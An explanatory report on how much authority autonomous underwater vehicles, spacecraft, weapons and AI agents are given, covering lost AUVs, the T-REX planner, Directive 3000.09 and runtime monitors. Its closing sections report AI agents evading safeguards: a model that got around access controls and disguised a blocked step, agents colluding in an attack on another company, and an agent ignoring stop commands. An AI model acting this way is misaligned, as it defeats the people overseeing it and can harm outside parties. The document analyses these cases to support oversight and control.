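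ABE, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer, was one of the first AUVs to survey the deep seabed without a cable. On 5 March 2010, during its 222nd dive, its ship abruptly lost contact with it off Chile. The team thought that one of the glass spheres that kept it buoyant had most likely imploded. At 3,000 metres the pressure is about 300 times that at the surface, and the shock from one imploding sphere can break those around it. If so, the vehicle would have lost its buoyancy and probably its electronics almost at once, and neither a drop weight nor an order to surface would have helped.

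Nereus could run on its own as an AUV, or pilots could control it through a hair-thin fibre-optic line. On 10 May 2014 it was about 9,900 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, northeast of New Zealand, when its support ship lost contact with it. Debris later floated to the surface, suggesting that it had imploded.

Nereus was probably on its fibre link when it was lost. If so, delay was not the problem, because a signal travels up ten kilometres of fibre in well under a millisecond. But an implosion is over within milliseconds, and a person needs about a fifth of a second to react. Live contact lets pilots steer around a rock or stop when a reading starts to drift, but they cannot respond to a part that breaks without warning. Inspecting the parts before a dive and limiting how deep and how often they go protect better against such failures.

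### Finding a cause without the vehicle

Abrupt silence at great depth suggests an implosion, and floating debris is much stronger evidence of one. A vehicle's position shows whether it was on course, but not necessarily why it stopped. Ran left none of this evidence, so its team could only consider what might have happened.

Investigators can recommend changes without choosing a single cause. The Autosub2 board could not decide between an abort command and a loss of power, but a bad connector could have produced either one, so better connectors were worth having in both cases. This works less well when the possible causes have nothing in common. If Ran might equally have hit the ice, lost its way or run out of power, no single repair would cover most of the possibilities.

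Lost vehicles also leave a gap in the data for the next risk assessment. The outside experts judged 63 Autosub3 faults, and the vehicle had returned after every one. A fault that sank the vehicle the first time it occurred could not have been on the list, because there would have been no log to describe it. The experts could consider whether a minor fault would become fatal under ice, but nobody asked them about faults that had never happened. The model may therefore have underestimated the risk from rare, sudden failures.

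Designers can equip a vehicle to send some evidence of what went wrong if it is lost. Autosub2's beacon worked after the vehicle was stranded, but its signal did not show whether the software had ordered an abort or the power had failed. A beacon with its own battery could use a different pattern of pings for each. That one bit of information would have settled the main question the inquiry could not answer.

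## Underwater vehicles that replan at sea

Ran and the Autosubs followed routes that people had programmed before each dive. Such routes work for mapping the seabed but work poorly for tracking a patch of algae or a cloud of sediment, which a current of 0.2 metres per second carries 17 km in a day. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California therefore developed T-REX (Teleo-Reactive Executive), an onboard planner that can change an AUV's mission while the vehicle is underwater.

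### How T-REX divides the planning

McGann, Py and colleagues, in *A Deliberative Architecture for AUV Control*, describe T-REX as the coordinator of several control loops that run at the same time. They call each loop a reactor. Each one handles part of the mission, looks a certain distance into the future, and has a limited time to produce a plan. A survey might use three, with times roughly like these:

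| Reactor | What it plans | How far ahead it looks | Time allowed for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Which areas to survey, and when to head for the recovery point | The whole mission | A minute or so |
| Navigator | The path through the current area | Several minutes | A few seconds |
| Executive | The next command to the vehicle | The present moment | None, since it reacts at once |

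The reactors communicate through timelines. A timeline records one thing about the vehicle, such as its position, with past values and planned future ones. Each timeline has one owner, and the other reactors can read it or ask the owner for a future value. Replanning works like this:

1. The mission manager asks the navigator to survey an area.
2. The navigator turns the request into waypoints and passes them to the executive.
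3. The executive commands the vehicle and reports what happened.
4. At each tick of a shared clock, every reactor compares the latest reports with its own plan.
5. If a report contradicts the plan, the reactor keeps the facts, drops the planned steps that no longer fit, and plans again from the vehicle's current state.

If a current delays the vehicle by two minutes, the navigator can adjust the path by itself. If the delay grows to an hour, the full survey no longer fits into the mission, so the mission manager has to drop an area from it.

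Dividing the problem also reduces the amount of searching. Twelve activities can go in about 479 million different orders, but if they are split into three groups of four, with the order of the groups already settled, each group has only 24. Even a good planner, which never tries every order, has far less to search. However, no reactor plans with every detail of the mission at once, so T-REX can miss a plan that a single large planner would have found.

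### What came from NASA

T-REX uses EUROPA, the successor to Remote Agent's planner. Kanna Rajan, one of T-REX's developers, had worked on Remote Agent at NASA. The Monterey team changed how planning and execution work together. Remote Agent's planner and executive used different languages, and after a failed task the spacecraft waited in standby for a new plan. An AUV that waited this way in a current would drift off its survey line.

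T-REX uses one language and one shared record of the vehicle's state for both jobs, according to the documentation of ROS, a robotics toolkit that once included a version of it. A reactor can therefore repair its part of the plan while the others carry on. The ROS version is no longer maintained, but the Monterey team kept developing the approach for marine robots. Rajan, Py and Barreiro (2012) present it as a general architecture for onboard decision-making in *Towards deliberative control in marine robotics*.

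### Sampling a layer of cloudy water

The team tested T-REX in Monterey Bay on thin sheets of cloudy water that carry sediment away from the seabed. These are hard to find because satellites cannot detect them and nobody knows exactly where they will be before a dive. The vehicle, a propeller-driven AUV called Dorado, carried ten 1.8-litre water samplers. Each could be filled only once, so the software had to decide when to use each one.

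McGann, Py and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, combined the planner with a program that estimated the probability that the vehicle was inside a layer. It used a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring a condition that sensors cannot measure directly from a series of noisy readings. If p is the previous probability, the model first allows for the vehicle's movement:

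predicted probability = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Here s is the chance of staying in a layer from one reading to the next, and e is the chance of entering one. The model then multiplies the odds by how much more likely the new reading is inside a layer than outside one.

If p is 20 percent, s is 90 percent and e is 5 percent, the predicted probability is 22 percent. A cloudy reading that is six times as likely inside a layer as outside raises it to 63 percent, and a second one raises it to 89 percent. A single odd reading therefore does not determine whether the vehicle is judged to be inside a layer, as it would with a simple threshold.

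T-REX used the estimate to survey more finely where a layer seemed likely and to trigger the samplers inside it. If the vehicle samples only when the estimated probability of being in the layer reaches 89 percent, about nine samples in ten should come from the layer, but it may return with empty samplers. A lower threshold fills more samplers, but some will hold water from outside the layer.

The trial showed that an AUV could find and sample a moving feature without help. It is harder to say how much better T-REX did than a fixed route would have, because the layers change between dives. A fair test would need a second vehicle in the same water at the same time.

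### The limits on T-REX

T-REX ran on its own computer and sent requests to the vehicle's main computer, which operated the motor and steering. The scientists set the survey area. The older control software on the main computer enforced a maximum depth, a minimum altitude above the seabed and a time limit, and could end the mission regardless of T-REX's plan.

The depth and altitude limits work together:

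deepest allowed depth = the smaller of D and (B − A)

D is the maximum depth, B is the depth of the seabed and A is the minimum altitude. If D is 200 metres and A is 10 metres, the vehicle may go down to 200 metres in deep water but only to 110 metres where the seabed is at 120 metres. The limit set by the seabed changes along the route, so the vehicle has to measure its altitude continuously.

The time limit also restricts how far T-REX can follow a feature. A vehicle 9 km from its recovery point needs 100 minutes to get there at 1.5 metres per second, so with two hours left it has 20 minutes for another pass.

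Another program enforced these limits on a separate computer, so a mistake in T-REX's model could waste a dive but could not remove a depth limit. The checks on the EO-1 satellite were less independent of the planner, because engineers generated them from the planner's own model.

### Following a front for five and a half days

Dorado's missions usually ended within a day. The institute's long-range AUV, Tethys, can stay at sea for weeks. *Feedback Motion Planning for Long-Range Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes it as combining the advantages of propeller-driven vehicles with those of vehicles that use very little propulsion. At 1 metre per second, it would travel about 1,800 km in three weeks.

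From 29 May to 4 June 2013, Tethys tracked an upwelling front in Monterey Bay, the boundary between cold water rising from below and ordinary layered water. The surface is much warmer than the water below it in layered water, but nearly the same temperature in upwelled water. Tethys moved up and down as it travelled to measure this difference. When it detected from the difference that it had crossed the front, it turned at an angle and crossed again, zigzagging along the front as the front moved.

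Tethys did this for five and a half days without a general planner like T-REX. It followed a prewritten rule with a few adjustable numbers, and its measurements determined where it turned. That is level E3 in the ECSS table. Such a rule is easy to inspect and test, but it works only for the feature it was written to detect.

In 2018 the institute and its partners used a similar approach north of Hawaii to study microbes in a layer rich in chlorophyll. One long-range AUV found the layer, noted its temperature, and drifted with the water at that temperature while taking samples. A second AUV circled the first to measure the surroundings. A robot at the surface tracked the sampling vehicle by sound and relayed messages by satellite, so people could follow the experiment and step in if necessary.

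*Feedback Motion Planning* proposes a third way to cope with currents. The software uses an ocean forecast to calculate in advance what the vehicle should do from every position it might reach, and stores these actions in a table. If a current pushes the vehicle off course, the software looks up the action for the new position instead of making a new plan. The lookup is quick, but the table grows fast. Even a grid of 100 by 100 positions at 20 depths has 200,000 entries, all of which depend on the forecast.

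### Why long-range vehicles run simple software

Energy gives designers a reason to keep the onboard software simple. An AUV uses power to push itself through the water and power to run its computers and sensors. If the second amount is H and the vehicle travels at speed v, the energy used per metre is

H / v + k × v²

where k depends on the vehicle's shape, size and propeller. Going slowly saves on propulsion but leaves the electronics running longer for each metre. The best speed is (H / 2k)^(1/3), and at that speed the greatest possible range is proportional to H^(−2/3). Doubling the power that the electronics draw cuts the range to 63 percent, even if the vehicle changes its speed to suit. A planning computer has to save enough wasted travel to pay for itself.

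Britain's National Oceanography Centre built Autosub Long Range, known to the public as Boaty McBoatface. In 2024 it travelled more than 2,000 km from Iceland to Scotland in 55 days, its longest journey until then, averaging about 0.4 metres per second, the speed of a glider. Operators choose where it goes and what it measures before each mission, and can change the plan by satellite when it surfaces. Between surfacings, it steers, holds its depth and responds to faults on its own.

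*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems* (2018), which uses an Autosub Long Range as its example of a modern AUV, describes the difficulty of adding capabilities while keeping the robustness typical of simple control systems, since versatile systems tend to be complex. It proposes using behaviour trees, a technique from computer games. The software runs through a tree of checks and actions many times a minute, always in the same order of priority. A tree for an AUV might check for a leak, then for a low battery, before continuing the survey. Engineers can add a new survey behaviour at the end without changing the leak check, but they still have to get the order right, since a check placed too low may never run.

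*Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) reports Woods Hole's sea trials of DINOS-R, a newer program, on Sentry, the AUV that succeeded ABE. DINOS-R plans and carries out missions in place of Sentry's older control software. It combines explicit rules, whose behaviour engineers can understand and repeat, with machine learning and quick reactions to events. The trials show that such a program can run on a working deep-sea vehicle, but not that it collects better data.

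### Orca and Ghost Shark

Navies are buying much larger vehicles. Boeing builds Orca for the US Navy, which describes it as an autonomous diesel-electric submarine with an interchangeable payload section. Orca is about 26 metres long with that section fitted, and the Navy wants it partly for laying mines. Boeing says Echo Voyager, the vehicle it based Orca on, can operate for months without a support ship.

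Ghost Shark is made by the Australian branch of the defence company Anduril. In September 2025 the Australian government announced a contract worth 1.7 billion Australian dollars for a fleet of them, and said they would be used for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. These public descriptions cover endurance and purpose, but not what either vehicle may decide about a target while out of contact.

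### The lost-communications rule in Directive 3000.09

The first version of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, contained an explicit rule for lost communications when it was issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not.

The old rule, set by the Department of Defense in 2012, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. These weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, such a system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator had not already selected. A torpedo that lost its link could continue towards the ship its operator had chosen but could not choose another itself.

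The 2023 version has a similar effect, but less directly. A weapon that can switch to choosing its own targets after losing contact is not purely semi-autonomous, so it generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. All weapons under the directive must also keep each attack within the time and area that commanders intended. If a weapon cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". In that case, a submerged vehicle with no link has to break off its attack, or at least hold it until contact returns.

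The change is smaller than it first appears, because the old rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review. But the old rule was easier to test, since an engineer could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if operators supervise them and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An underwater vehicle out of contact could hardly meet these conditions. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

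The directive does not cover mines or unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to an unarmed Orca on a survey or to a mine once an Orca has laid it. It also does not bind Australia. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

An enemy can also cut communications on purpose. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that both versions of the directive list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it balanced rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate these weapons to harm civilians or friendly forces.

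The rules may soon change again. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan (2026) discussed it in late July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no new version had been announced by early October.

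## How the cases limit delegated authority, and what applies to AI agents

The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications covered one decision, whether a weapon that had lost its link could choose a new target. Operators of civilian spacecraft and underwater vehicles have to settle many smaller decisions in advance, and they have drawn the line in very different places:

| Case | What the vehicle may decide | Who sets the limits | What it does without contact | Is stopping safe? | What operators can check afterwards |
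|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | Its schedule, and commands to some equipment | The project team | Continues its plan | Yes | Telemetry |
| Cassini in cruise | How to respond to a fault | JPL engineers | Enters safe mode, then tries its spare radio parts | Yes, except in a critical event | Telemetry, once the link is back |
| EO-1 satellite | Which images to keep, and whether to take another | Operators and scientists | Continues until the next pass | Yes | Records of its decisions, but not deleted images |
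| AEGIS on Curiosity | Which rock to measure | Scientists and engineers | Finishes the measurement and waits | Yes | The picture and the chemical data |
| AutoNav on Perseverance | The path between waypoints | Route planners and engineers | Finishes the drive and parks | Usually | Images and drive data |
| Perseverance's landing | The landing point, within 600 metres | Engineers, with a hazard map | Continues the landing | No | Descent pictures and sensor data |
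| OSIRIS-REx at Bennu | Whether to touch down or back away | The team, with a hazard map and a risk threshold | Continues, or backs away if the risk is too high | Yes, by backing away | Pictures and flight data |
| Slocum glider | How to steer, and when to abort | The pilot and the manufacturer | Surfaces, calls and continues; aborts if it finds no sign of having surfaced | Usually, at the surface | A log with the reason for each abort |
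| T-REX on Dorado | Where to survey and when to take samples | Scientists and engineers | Continues until its time limit | Yes, at the surface | Water samples and logs |
| nupiri muka at an ice shelf | When to turn back | Its team | Stays outside without a go-ahead; once inside, completes its route and returns | Only outside the ice | Everything, if it comes back |

Three factors explain most of the differences between the cases: how much the mission loses by waiting for people, how much harm a wrong decision can do, and whether the vehicle can stop safely while it waits. AEGIS may pick any rock that fits the profile because picking a dull one does almost no harm. A mistake by AutoNav could lose the rover, but the rover can park almost anywhere, so engineers made it stop when its wheels slip too much or its position becomes too uncertain. A descending lander cannot stop safely and must carry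 on. An AUV under an ice shelf cannot stop safely either, so nupiri muka's team makes its decision while the vehicle is still circling outside.

### A rule for when to delegate

A simple rule follows from these cases. Let the vehicle decide when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected loss from the vehicle's errors:

W > p × L

W is the expected loss from waiting for people, p is the chance that the vehicle makes a harmful error, and L is the loss from that error. W is only the value of the lost time if the vehicle can wait safely, but it may equal the value of the whole vehicle if it can't.

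The following example measures losses in days of a rover's working life. The 7 percent figure comes from AEGIS's results on Curiosity, and the other numbers are invented.

| Decision | Loss from waiting | Chance of a harmful error | Loss from the error | Expected loss from errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser target | 0.3 days | 7% | 0.1 days | 0.007 days | Delegate |
| Drive on firm ground | 1 day | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 days | 0.01 days | Delegate |
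| Drive on sand | 1 day | 1 in 200 | 1,000 days | 5 days | Wait |
| Landing | 1,000 days | 1 in 10 | 1,000 days | 100 days | Delegate |

The two drives differ only in the chance of an error, and the answer changes when that chance passes 1 in 1,000. People use the same reasoning when they mark keep-out zones on a map, letting AutoNav drive on firm ground but not on sand.

Under the rule, the software should control the landing however unreliable it is, because waiting would certainly cause a crash. The rule therefore can't be used to judge whether the software is good enough. People have to decide that earlier, when they can still choose a safer site or postpone the launch.

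Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, found a weakness in any rule that has an agent choose only once between acting and asking. They built software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a group of researchers. If an assistant asked its user and the user never answered, everyone else could be left waiting too. They solved this by planning a sequence of steps in advance. For example, the assistant could first try to decide by itself, then postpone the meeting to gain time if it couldn't decide, and only then ask its user.

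Vehicle operators also plan for times when nobody answers, and the Slocum glider and nupiri muka each have a default for this. Backing away from an asteroid gains time, as postponing a meeting does. Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculation's result, and flight rules do this for a spacecraft.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on p, which is often unknown. If software has no failures in n independent tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a drive's failure rate is below the 1 in 1,000 threshold therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The test conditions also have to resemble real ones, as Remote Agent's deadlock in space suggests.

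The rule also has a problem with irreversible losses. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected losses from driving and waiting are equal, so the rule favors neither. But a rover that took that risk on 1,000 drives would have a 63 percent chance of being lost. An average is of little use to an owner with only one vehicle, who cannot make up for its loss with another. The director who set a maximum probability of loss for Autosub3 avoided this problem, because no expected benefit could override that limit.

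The rule also assumes that people decide perfectly. One mistaken command ended contact with Viking Lander 1, and another pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. A fairer comparison adds the expected loss from human error to W, which makes delegation look somewhat better.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can limit the harm from complex software even when nobody knows how often it will fail. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches the complex software and can take over from it. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. The backup can be less capable than the software it replaces. It only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the system safe, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

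Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, apply this to satellites controlled by neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain or predict in new situations. The protection works like this:

1. The network proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor checks the command against set limits, or calculates where it would take the satellite.
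3. If the result is acceptable, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor either alters the command just enough to make it safe or switches to a backup, such as safe mode.

The monitor has to act before the satellite reaches a limit, because turning takes time to stop. If a satellite is turning towards the Sun at a rate ω and its backup can slow the turn at a rate α, it needs an angle of

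ω² / 2α

to stop. At 1 degree per second, slowing by 0.05 degrees per second every second, that is 10 degrees. If a sensor must stay 45 degrees from the Sun, the monitor has to take over at 55.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a network on a small satellite in orbit. The network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight that added attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

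In orbit, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds, it could no longer do this and stay on the target, so it correctly gave up the target. A separate watchdog program estimates from the network's internal activity how well the network will perform. When the team applied the program to the flight data, the estimate began to decline at about 900 seconds. That would have given almost six minutes' warning, although in only one scenario. The paper does not show how well the safety monitor would have stopped a bad command, and leaves that to later work.

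*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) reports simulations in which a safety filter prevented every violation of a forbidden pointing zone. Some runs still failed to settle on their target, which the study attributes to the neural network controlling the spacecraft.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar limit in cars. When higher-level software gave faulty commands, keeping the vehicle safe did not ensure that it carried out its mission correctly, since a car can take the wrong exit without hitting anything.

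T-REX's separate depth and altitude limits resemble runtime assurance, as did the fault protection that could shut down Remote Agent. But a monitor helps only if it can switch to a safe alternative and does not share the main software's error. Schiaparelli met neither condition, because it could not stop falling and its landing software relied on a single estimate of its attitude, which was wrong.

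### The case for using the same limits on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use files, accounts and other programs. Some agents now work for hours or days without anyone watching. The people in charge of an agent, unlike a Mars rover's operators, could usually answer it within minutes, but they cannot read everything it does. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, reviewing them all at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If only ten of them are hard to undo, reviewing just those takes five minutes.

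The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that engineers can control AI with methods much like those used in other fields. These include giving a system only the access it needs, stopping it automatically at preset thresholds, and making its actions reversible. The paper offers them as alternatives to trusting the model completely or having a person approve every step, since people who approve everything end up doing so without scrutiny. In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had made.

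*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's tasks by features such as how serious a failure would be, how easily people can check the result, and whether they can undo it. An agent might be free to draft an email but face stricter limits on sending it. This is close to the reasoning behind AEGIS, which can choose widely among harmless targets but has no freedom to choose targets near the rover.

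An agent also needs an off switch that works even if the agent ignores commands. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher whose agent began deleting her email in bulk and ignored repeated commands to stop until she ended the program herself. On Deep Space 1, the experiment manager could shut down Remote Agent from outside. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost access to their tools, including when they work as a team.

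An AI agent can usually stop safely, which makes it more like a rover than a lander. A paused program keeps its files and loses only time. An agent halfway through moving a live database is an exception, and operators should plan for such cases as a mission team plans for a critical event.

### Agents that work around their limits

The vehicles have narrow jobs, and their engineers can state what counts as success. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that a clear definition of success makes reliable engineering possible, and that a future AI able to found and run a company by itself would not have one. Nobody could write down what such a system should do each day, because its value would lie in thinking of things nobody had planned. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, since a capable system could find loopholes.

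That argument is strongest for very general systems. Many agents today have much narrower jobs, and one reader of the essay replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at particular tasks. But even a narrow job can involve open-ended tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list every way a language-model agent might fail. It concludes that agents need several layers of runtime protection rather than a single safeguard, but it doesn't rule out safeguards borrowed from engineering.

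Average scores also reveal little about where an agent will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures runs each task several times and calculates

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages the results. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are right 50 percent of the time, but people can safely delegate to the second agent if they know which tasks it can do.

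The most important difference is that vehicles fail by accident, whereas an AI agent may try to get around its controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In limited internal use, it got around controls on outside access and disguised a step that an automatic check had blocked.

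Persistence weakens safeguards that would be adequate against accidents. If a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 1 percent for one attempt and 87 percent for 200. An agent that learns from each failure may need fewer.

Agents can also defeat redundancy by working together. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Engineers therefore cannot assume that agents will fail independently, as they might assume of two well-separated parts of a glider. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode does not show how often ordinary agents behave this way.

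Checking one command at a time is not enough either. OpenAI found that each of an agent's steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Huang makes the same point about permissions, which people usually grant for single operations even though the harm appears in the outcome. This can happen even when the agent stays within its limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that many accidents happen when every part of a system works as intended.

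### Whether people can learn from the first failures

OpenAI paused access to the model after the failures. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long periods, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

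This supports staged release more than it supports preset limits. The limits failed, but people found the problems while the model had few users and could still be withdrawn. The evidence comes from the model's developer, which gave no failure rates, and the test lasted only a few weeks.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses spacecraft to argue that this approach will eventually break down. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked slowly during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those months. The essay also cites Viking Lander 1, where the faulty update cut off the means of sending a correction. If a very capable AI cut off people's means of correcting it, they might get no second attempt.

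OpenAI agrees that tests never fully match real use, but concludes that companies should release models gradually and learn from what goes wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* also expects a system to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with more. Both positions depend on early failures being small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to learn from. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* doubts that early failures would be similar enough, because an AI with real power would face situations that no safe test could include.

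The failures in 2026 were survivable, which is good evidence for staged release with present agents but weak evidence about much more capable ones. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Viking Lander 1 would have met a similar definition after its last command, but it was alone on Mars and could harm nobody. An agent connected to other companies' computers lacks that isolation, so its operators need to keep the controls that pause it and cut off its access on systems it cannot change.
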